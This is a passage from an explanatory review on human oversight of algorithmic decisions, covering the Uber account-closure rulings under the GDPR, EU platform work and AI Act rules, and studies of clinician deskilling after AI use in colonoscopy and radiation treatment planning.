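*Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025) describes a controlled economic experiment that compares management by a human, by an algorithm, and by an algorithm under human oversight. The outcomes are the performance of the decisions and the workers' trust. The experiment is designed to test whether a human overseer improves an algorithm's management decisions. Case studies cannot establish this because they do not show what would have happened without the overseer.

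The researchers' preliminary findings suggest that oversight can improve decisions and increase trust. The abstract gives no number of participants or effect sizes, so the findings indicate only the direction of the effect. It also leaves out whether the overseen algorithm did better than both alternatives. That comparison matters because Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI does not, on average, beat the better of the two.

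Higher trust among workers would be weaker evidence that oversight works than better decisions would be. Workers might accept a shift plan more readily because a person had signed it, even if that person approved every plan without reading it. The experiment concerns digital labour platforms, where the overseer and the worker may never meet. In a warehouse, the overseer may have to face the worker the next morning, which could make overrides more considerate or less impartial.

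### Letting workers help design the system

In the OECD study *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) tested consultation earlier, when the parties could still change the design. Workers at three German manufacturing firms took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated algorithmic management system. Its settings could be changed in ways that affected the firm's productivity and the workers' job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then consulted on the design.

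In the consultations, the parties agreed on a design that, in their judgment, preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. Milanez treats this as a possible "win-win" outcome. The study's abstract does not specify the changes they agreed on or give figures for productivity or job quality. According to the abstract, the stakeholders "deem" the gains preserved, which is a weaker claim than saying that output stayed the same.

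The participants' judgment still has some value, because workers know which instructions would be irritating or unworkable and managers know which losses of output they could accept. If both sides approve a design, the employer is less likely to face the refusals and removed sensors that engineers reported in the logistics case. But people who have just negotiated a compromise have a reason to think well of it, and they may underestimate problems that appear only after weeks of use. Job quality is especially hard to judge from a simulation, since a strict pace that a participant can tolerate for an afternoon can be exhausting over a month.

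Three firms are also too few to show how often consultation would succeed. All three were German manufacturers, and Germany gives works councils unusually strong rights over monitoring technology. Managers have more reason to compromise when the works council can withhold approval. Firms that let researchers run such an experiment may have better relations with their employees than most. Milanez calls for studies with more participants in other sectors and countries.

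A stronger test would have comparable groups of workers use either the original or the negotiated design for several months. The firm would record output and errors, and ask workers who had not taken part in the negotiations about the quality of their jobs. A third group could use a version that engineers had improved without consulting anyone, to separate the value of consultation from the value of revising a first draft.

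## Dismissed Uber drivers and the legal test of human review

In the European Union, a dismissal may be lawful only if someone had a real chance to set aside what the software reported about the worker, as managers at Amazon's Polish warehouses sometimes could. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied such a test to Uber on 4 April 2023, after the company had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Three of the drivers were in the United Kingdom and one was in Portugal, according to *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023). A driver without an account gets no rides from Uber, so closing the account amounts to a dismissal whether or not the driver is legally an employee.

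### How Uber closed the accounts

According to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber sent each driver a message saying it had deactivated their account because of fraudulent activity. The decision was final. Three of the four messages gave no details of the alleged fraud.

Uber argued that people had made the decisions to close the drivers' accounts. Its software, ERAF, used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the decision. WageIndicator's *April 2023* places the team in Kraków. Internal protocols required the reviewers to consider facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, both had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021, the district court accepted Uber's description, found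 that the process involved "meaningful human intervention", and rejected the drivers' claim.

The Court of Appeal looked for evidence that the reviewers had influenced the decisions, and for three of the drivers it found none. Uber did not explain what influence the reviewers had, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Uber also gave no examples or numbers of cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, before deciding whether to close the account. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted in a summary by Turner (2023), a barrister on the drivers' side.

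The remaining driver lost. Uber's message had described the behaviour in question, and nobody disputed Uber's statement that its staff had interviewed the driver before closing the account. The court therefore found it plausible enough that a person had really intervened.

The ruling does not establish what the reviewers in Kraków did with each file. Uber lost because, although it held the records, it did not show that its reviewers did more than confirm what the software had flagged. The same team might have convinced the court with a log of the fraud signals it had rejected. An interview is imperfect evidence of an open mind, because a reviewer can interview a driver after making the decision.

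### Article 22 of the GDPR

The court applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Closing a driver's Uber account had both legal and similarly significant effects, since it ended the driver's contract and cut off a source of income.

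Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by paying someone just to click "confirm". *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the guidelines as requiring more than a symbolic contribution, from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. BDK Advokati adds that this person must take all relevant data into account. A reviewer whose authority exists only in a job description therefore does not meet the test.

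The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. The court held that the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant credit. A dismissed worker could argue by analogy that a fraud score is itself an automated decision if reviewers almost always follow it. The analogy is imperfect because the agency and the lender were separate companies, while Uber's software and reviewers were part of the same company.

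The Amsterdam ruling also made a worker's right to an explanation depend on whether the human review was genuine. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, and the court limited this right to solely automated ones. For those decisions, a company has to disclose which factors it considered and their overall weight, in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons. The court accepted that trade secrets could justify withholding some details but not everything. The three drivers who had not been interviewed won access to this information, but the interviewed driver did not.

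Metikoš criticises the limit because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. The Austrian data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020, when it granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had not complied with the ruling requiring an explanation and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). These penalties concerned two of the drivers.

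### The fine of August 2026

In the court case, Uber could point to reviewers, but in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for decisions in which the authority found no human involvement. The authority's case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. In these decisions, Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French authority, CNIL.

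Uber has appealed, so the findings are not final. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company denies ever automating permanent account closures. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary blocks for suspected fraud, which Uber says are usually brief.

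If the courts uphold the authority's view, a company cannot comply with Article 22 by adding a human reviewer only at the last step. If software blocks a driver for a week, the driver loses a week's income from the app, even if someone then reads the file carefully.

WIE International, a foundation suing Uber in the Netherlands, wants to apply Article 22 to the software that assigns rides to drivers and sets their pay for each one. Nobody could review every ride the way a risk team reviews fraud cases. If the foundation wins, Uber might have to rely on one of the article's exceptions or change how the software works.

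### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, has more detailed rules for people who work through apps. Its rules on automated management cover self-employed people as well as employees. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, and any equally harmful decision. A platform that wants to suspend a suspected fraudster at three in the morning therefore needs someone on duty to decide.

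Article 10 also requires a platform to have enough people overseeing the software, with the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for using that authority. The Amazon managers lacked this protection. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how the system's decisions affect workers, and it must involve the workers' representatives. If it finds that decisions have violated workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent more such decisions, which can mean changing the system or abandoning it.

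The requirements on competence and protection apply to people whose function is to oversee and evaluate the system, while the rule on closing accounts requires only "a human being". A platform could therefore argue that the employee who closes accounts need not meet those requirements. A court might well reject this reading because it would defeat much of the article's purpose, but the text does not rule it out.

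Article 11 sets out what the platform owes the worker, with deadlines:

| What the worker can expect | Time limit |
|---|---|
| An explanation in plain language, spoken or written, and a competent contact person to discuss it with | Without undue delay |
| Written reasons for closing or suspending an account, or for refusing payment | At the latest, the day the decision takes effect |
| A precise and reasoned written reply to a request for review | Two weeks after the request |
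| Correction of a decision that violated the worker's rights, or compensation if correction is impossible | Two weeks for a correction |

These rights apply to decisions that an automated system has taken or supported. A platform therefore cannot avoid them by adding a human reviewer, whereas the Amsterdam court's reading of the GDPR allows this. The interviewed Uber driver would have a right to written reasons under the directive. However, Article 11 does not cover self-employed people who count as business users under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, and this may exclude some drivers.

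### Which countries met the deadline

The EU directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) lists Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted laws by 1 December. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists the same three countries and Lithuania.

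Simet and Bacciarelli, writing for Human Rights Watch, found that about half of the other countries were debating legislation. Eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which can fine them, but that does little for a courier who loses an account in the meantime. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a worker generally cannot enforce an unimplemented directive against a private company.

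### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies beyond platforms. It classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to hire, promote or dismiss people, to monitor and evaluate their performance, or to assign tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. It divides responsibility for human oversight between the system's developer and the employer using it.

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that an overseer can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable the overseer to stay aware of automation bias. The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not be enough to prevent that bias.

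Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them and of the main elements of that decision. This right also applies when a person makes the decision based on the AI's output.

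None of these articles requires a human to make the decision to dismiss someone, and none protects an overseer from reprisals the way the platform directive does. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an employer can comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. For example, an employer could train a reviewer and give her a working override button, but assign her so many files that she confirms them all.

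The duties on employment systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, provides for postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### The gap for ordinary employees

A warehouse worker ranked and flagged by software may be managed much like an Uber driver, but the Platform Work Directive does not cover warehouses that hire their staff in the usual way. EU law protects this worker through Article 22 of the GDPR, which a company can avoid through genuine human review, and through the AI Act once its duties apply. Unlike the directive, neither law requires a company to reply within two weeks or a human to decide every dismissal.

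Ordinary employees have other protections that self-employed drivers often lack. In most EU countries, they can challenge an unjustified dismissal in court, and the employer has to defend its reasons however it reached the decision. In Germany, an employer with a works council must also hear its views before any dismissal. But these rights apply late in the process and do not cover most of the smaller decisions about shifts, targets and ratings that can lead to a dismissal.

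In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law that would close much of this gap. It recommended that humans always make decisions on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay and discipline. It also called for human oversight of all algorithmic management, and for workers to receive information about the systems and explanations of decisions that affect them. The recommendations do not bind employers, since only the Commission can propose such a law.

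The Commission plans to introduce new rules mainly through the Quality Jobs Act. It began consulting employers' organisations and unions on the act in December 2025, with algorithmic management among the topics, and planned to propose it at the end of 2026. Parliament and the national governments must then agree on a text, so enforceable rights are likely to take years.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows companies to make significant decisions about people without human involvement. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or union membership.

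If there was no "meaningful human involvement" in a decision, the company must tell the person about it and allow them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. One factor in judging whether there was meaningful involvement is how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

British law therefore accepts an automated dismissal if a person is available to review it afterwards, whereas EU law prohibits it unless an exception applies. A nominal reviewer is a problem in both systems. In the UK, a company could cite a nominal reviewer to avoid providing the safeguards, and a court would then have to decide whether the review was meaningful.

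### An invented dismissal after 40 seconds of review

Suppose a delivery platform's AI flags a courier for marking parcels as delivered when they were not. A reviewer opens the file, reads a risk score and a short summary, and closes the courier's account after 40 seconds. She does not contact the courier or look at the delivery photographs. She reviews 90 files an hour and has disagreed with the software in three of her last 1,000. The table assumes that all the EU rules are in force and cover the courier.

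| Rule | Is the review sufficient? | What the courier can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, because she adds nothing to the software's assessment | A ruling that the decision was unlawful, unless an exception applies, and information about its logic |
| Platform Work Directive | Arguably for closing the account, since a human did it, but probably not as effective oversight | Written reasons that day and a reply to a request for review within two weeks |
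| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Possibly, if she has the training, authority and support to override | An explanation of the AI's role under Article 86 |
| UK law | Probably not meaningful, but the platform may dismiss by machine | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |

If the courier were an ordinary employee of a parcel company, the directive would not apply, but the GDPR and the AI Act still would.

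Uber's process sounded more careful than the invented platform's. It required two reviewers to agree and to look beyond the software, but it failed the legal test for lack of evidence. The invented platform has plenty of evidence, but its logs show how little the reviewer does. The courier would still have to obtain those logs, for example through the court, because the courier cannot tell from a message about a closed account how long the reviewer spent on the case.

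The reviewer may rarely disagree because the software is rarely wrong, as the platform could argue, or because she misses its errors. If 5% of the 1,000 couriers were innocent, she would have saved at most three of those 50. Errors on that scale are conceivable. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third reported at least one deactivation by an algorithm, and nearly half of these were later cleared. The platform could test its software by having someone else investigate a random sample of closed accounts, as the X-ray factory could test a sample of cleared parts.

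Even a perfect result would not settle the case under Article 22, which concerns how a company reaches a decision. If the human review is nominal, the system still decides alone, however accurate it is. For a meaningful review, the platform would have to let the reviewer see the photographs, hear the courier's account and take the time to weigh them. If each file then took 20 minutes, she could handle three an hour instead of 90, so the platform would need 30 times as many reviewers or would have to flag far fewer couriers.

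### Whether review duties legitimise bad systems

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that duties of this kind can do harm. People often cannot provide the oversight that the policies expect, as many of the experiments on automation bias also suggest. Requiring it anyway can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and let the organisation shift blame to the reviewer. The paper concerns governments, and recommends that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

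The Uber case gives this objection some support. The district court ruled against the drivers because Uber had a risk team, although Uber had not shown that the team changed any outcomes. Because of the interview, the remaining driver later lost the Article 22 claim and was denied the explanation. In response to the ruling, a company might add a short interview to every dismissal without changing its fraud software.

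Without Article 22, the drivers would have had much less to bring to court. The rule let them make Uber account for its reviewers, and three of them won a right to information that the company had refused to give. It also gave the Dutch authority grounds for a fine large enough to matter to Uber, which has since stopped the practices it was fined for. A requirement to justify the software before use would not have helped these drivers once Uber had closed their accounts.

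Enforcement was slow and depended on outside help. The App Drivers & Couriers Union supported the drivers, and enforcement took an appeal and then penalty payments. The fine came four to eight years after the events. It does not compensate the French drivers and could still be overturned on appeal. A courier who has just lost an income could hardly pursue such a case alone.

The objection is strongest against rules that reward a company for adding a reviewer. Under the Amsterdam court's reading of the GDPR, human involvement removes both the prohibition on fully automated decisions and the right to an explanation, so the company gains by making its review look genuine. The company gains less under the Platform Work Directive, because workers can demand reasons and a reply whether software took the decision or only supported it. A worker who knows the reasons can point out a mistake by the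 software that the reviewer missed.

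## Colonoscopy: detection without AI after AI became routine

EU law requires competent overseers, but a person who was competent when the software arrived may not stay competent. *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of such a decline among clinicians in only one study, which concerned colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera into the patient's colon and watches the picture on a monitor, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze* describes. She looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, mostly while slowly withdrawing the tube, and removes those she finds.

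Detection software analyses the camera's picture in real time and marks anything that looks like a growth. The system in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* draws a blue square around it. The doctor sees the same picture in full, not only the marked areas, and can find growths the software has missed. The software cannot find an adenoma hidden behind a fold, because the camera does not show it.

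The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Because nobody knows how many adenomas a patient had, the rate can't measure the share of them that the doctor found, so it depends on the patients as well as the doctor.

### Four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using detection software in November and December 2021. The centres were in a trial in which the software switched on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. They excluded each centre's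 first 100 examinations after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

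At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in 184 of the 648 patients they later examined without AI, 39 more than they did.

The published 95% interval for the fall in the detection rate, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, follows from the counts. A rate *p* in *n* examinations has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the variance of the difference between two independent rates is the sum of their variances. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(0.284 × 0.716/795 + 0.224 × 0.776/648), or about 2.29 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.5 points, to either side of the observed fall of 6.05 points.

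Budzyń and colleagues also calculated an odds ratio. Before AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 patients and none in 569, so the odds were 0.40. Afterwards the odds were 145 to 503, or 0.29, giving an odds ratio of 0.73. After adjustment for the patients' sex, age group and alarm symptoms, and for differences between doctors, the ratio was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89. A ratio of 0.69 would lower a detection rate of 28.4% to about 21.5%, so the adjustments make the fall slightly larger.

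### Chance, different patients and heavier workload

The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur in about nine of every 1,000 such comparisons. The detection rate fell more among the five female doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 male doctors, from 25.2% to 22.4%. The men's decline could be due to chance. The five women did about a quarter of the examinations but account for about two-thirds of the total fall.

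Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had initially been highest. In UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk. Budzyń and colleagues mention another possibility, regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually high rate for three months has probably had some luck and will tend to do worse in the next three. This could explain why the rate fell more at some centres than at others, but it doesn't easily explain why it fell at all four.

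The patients also changed. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and only 15% of younger ones. Even if the share of older patients fell by six percentage points, the detection rate would fall by only just over one point. The adjustment for age was crude because it only separated patients under 60 from the rest. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

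Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived. The centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the researchers did not record. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers such differences a major concern and adds that the study does not make clear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to colonoscopy with or without AI.

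In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. But these figures exclude screening examinations, which the suspension had reduced, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less, or not at all. Budzyń and colleagues did not have withdrawal times, which would have helped to show whether the doctors were hurrying.

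The results with AI on are another reason to suspect that something other than the absence of AI lowered detection. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same device raised detection by about 20%. If nothing else had changed in Poland, a gain of that size would have raised the rate from 28.4% to about 34%, but the rate with AI was 25.3%. Something may therefore have lowered detection whether or not the software was on, such as a change in patients or a habit of searching less carefully. The comparison is rough because the 20% comes from other doctors and patients, and the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance.

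### Lost skill or less attention

According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" in an accompanying commentary. But the study's numbers make it doubtful that a lack of practice caused the fall in detection, because the doctors still did at least 648 examinations without AI in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Osmani also questions whether doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill within three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

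A much longer period without practice can have that effect. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their firm removed the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Budzyń and colleagues also point to attention more than skill. They suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes over less of the picture when detection software was on, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Zhou calls the eye movements a potential mechanism, but notes that the experiment did not test how earlier use of AI affects a doctor's performance.

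In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that, unlike automation bias, it develops over time, as people practise the part of a task that a tool reliably takes over less and turn their attention to other parts. A doctor might spend less effort scanning each image for growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The argument is reasonable for examinations with AI, but the Polish study contains no evidence that other parts of the work improved. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, for instance, stayed the same.

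In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that doctors may wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. They note that the study did not count sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues agree that the effect could be larger for these lesions because they take more mental effort to find. They describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and write that clinical studies must still determine whether the effect is genuine.

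Both letters recommend regular periods of work with the AI off. The Polish doctors already had such periods, since they did almost half of their later examinations without AI. If AI did cause the fall, alternating between working with and without it was not enough to prevent it. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

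### The comparison groups in earlier trials

If using AI makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit. In the later Polish period, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both rates were lower than the rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the control examinations in earlier randomised trials may also have been done by doctors whom AI had already affected.

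Trials could be greatly exaggerating the benefit of AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. If earlier use of AI had lowered the second figure by six percentage points, as it may have done in Poland, only two points of the eight-point difference would be a real gain. Nothing yet shows that this happened, and Zhou objects that one would have to check whether the control-group doctors in each trial had used AI before. The argument also assumes that AI caused the Polish fall.

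In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues note that many observational studies of AI in ordinary practice found no benefit. Their hypothesis could explain this, but so could other differences between trials and daily work. A trial can avoid the problem by measuring each doctor's performance before they first use AI.

### Later results from Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre had AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors kept working both with and without it. The researchers compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without, in patients with similar characteristics. Detection without AI did not decline. It improved among doctors whose initial detection rate was at least 25% and stayed about the same among the others.

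Doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill. It is also unclear how well the groups matched. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors had found significantly more invasive cancers without AI, and suggested that the software distracts them with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. They argue that detection of cancers averaging 20.6 mm across is unlikely to depend on AI, so the groups probably differed in some unmeasured way. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens confidence in the matching.

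*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by thirteen Norwegian doctors in three successive phases, before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 mm or more.

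| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. This gain was measured against their performance before they had used AI, so it cannot come from a control group that AI had already weakened. They did not clearly keep the gain, since the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03 (95% interval 0.79 to 1.34) after adjusting for differences between doctors but not between patients.

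Experienced doctors, the group that resembles the Polish one, had a detection rate 1.1 percentage points lower after AI was removed than before it was introduced. The 95% interval, calculated as for the Polish counts, runs from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 2.7. A lasting fall as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one remains possible.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. A temporary loss would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. But the Norwegian doctors did no planned examinations without AI during the trial's middle phase, so nobody knows whether their unaided detection fell and then recovered, or never fell.

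The two studies also measured different things. In Poland, detection of advanced adenomas did not fall, so the doctors probably missed mainly small or early growths. The Norwegian study counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it could have overlooked the same change.

The evidence on doctors who learn with AI is even thinner. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

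### A trial that could separate skill from attention

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works one period with AI and one without, in random order. This keeps differences between doctors from skewing the comparison. But any loss of skill that outlasts the use of AI will carry over into the next period and make the two harder to compare.

A trial could randomly choose which centres introduce AI now and which wait a year. Both groups would experience the same seasons and changes in national screening, so a fall in unaided detection only in the first group would suggest that AI caused it. The researchers would measure unaided detection before AI is introduced, on randomly chosen days during its use, and several times after it is removed. They would also record colonoscope withdrawal times and eye movements.

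To tell lost skill from reduced attention, the researchers would also need to test the doctors when they are trying their hardest. The researchers could show them recordings that contain known adenomas, tell them that no AI will help and reward a high score. If the doctors who had used AI did worse than before and the waiting group did not, the AI users would have lost some ability to recognise adenomas. If the AI users did as well as before on the test but found fewer adenomas in patients, reduced attention would be the more likely cause.

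Recordings do not test how well a doctor handles the tube. To test this, a second doctor could re-examine some patients immediately, and the researchers could check whether each adenoma the first doctor missed had appeared on her screen. If it had, she failed to notice or recognise it; otherwise, she never brought it into view.

Such a trial would need about 820 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and about 3,400 for a fall half as large. The true numbers would be higher, because examinations by the same doctor tend to resemble each other. In Poland, each doctor did on average only 42 unaided examinations before AI was introduced and 34 afterwards, too few to tell which doctors had become worse.

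## Radiation treatment planning: a year of approving AI plans

The colonoscopy studies counted growths but could not show how the doctors' way of working had changed. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) shows more about how work changed but includes few measurements. The team spent a year watching and questioning cancer specialists whose software had begun to draft radiation treatment plans.

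### How a radiation plan is made

A radiation plan sets the angles, strength and shape of the beam so that the tumour receives enough radiation and the organs around it receive as little as possible. Jafar and Jia (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy*, describe the usual process. A radiation oncologist, the doctor in charge, prescribes a dose for the tumour and sets limits for nearby healthy tissue. A planner, usually a dosimetrist, enters these aims into planning software, which calculates the machine settings that come closest to meeting them. The first result might protect the bladder but leave part of the tumour with too little radiation, in which case the planner adjusts the aims and runs the software again. The oncologist then judges whether the plan suits the patient, a medical physicist checks the technical side, and either can ask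 for changes. The planner's part takes hours, and revisions can add days. Stanford tells its patients to expect about a week.

Nobody knows the best possible plan for a patient, so the planner has to decide when to stop looking for a better one. Planners do not always judge this well. Jafar and Jia cite an analysis of a clinical trial in which 9.1% of patients received plans that needlessly raised the risk of complications in healthy tissue by 10%. A second opinion can't always settle the question, because several plans may be valid for the same patient.

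Ehsan and colleagues studied a commercial AI system, which they call RadPlan, during its first 12 months of routine use at the five sites of a North American hospital group. RadPlan drafts a treatment plan, and its screen compares the dose it predicts for an organ with the limit in the treatment protocol. Clinicians review and adjust the draft, and a physician still has to approve the plan.

### Twelve months with RadPlan

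The study had 42 participants: 15 oncologists, 12 physicists, seven dosimetrists and eight administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

In the early months, planning became 15% faster, the plans improved slightly and staff felt more confident. "These numbers are gold," one administrator said. But the researchers also saw that one dosimetrist, who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's. "Maybe I'm skipping some of my usual tinkering," she told them. No errors followed, and plan quality stayed within acceptable bounds. The plan counts describe only this dosimetrist, but several others also began to rely on RadPlan's first suggestion.

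Trying fewer alternatives may be sensible. If RadPlan's draft is already as good as the best of four handmade plans, a longer search only delays treatment. Jafar and Jia cite research on aggressive brain tumours in which each day of waiting raised the risk of death by 2%. But part of the 15% saving may come from staff searching less. The hospital could measure any resulting loss in plan quality by having a second planner look for a better plan in a random sample of approved cases. Ehsan and colleagues report no such check.

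Some participants also began to doubt their own judgment. A physicist said that RadPlan's suggestions had all started to look right, even when they weren't perfect. An oncologist with 16 years of experience used to sense at once when something was off in a complex plan, but said this now happened less often: "My intuition is rusting." Another physicist reported doubting themselves even when they disagreed with the AI.

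By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they were slower and less proficient at planning by hand than a year earlier. One of them said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload without RadPlan, but that alone doesn't show a loss of skill. If RadPlan cuts the time per plan by 15%, a planner whose skill has not changed would need about 18% more time per plan without it. The hospital was also using the time saved to treat more patients.

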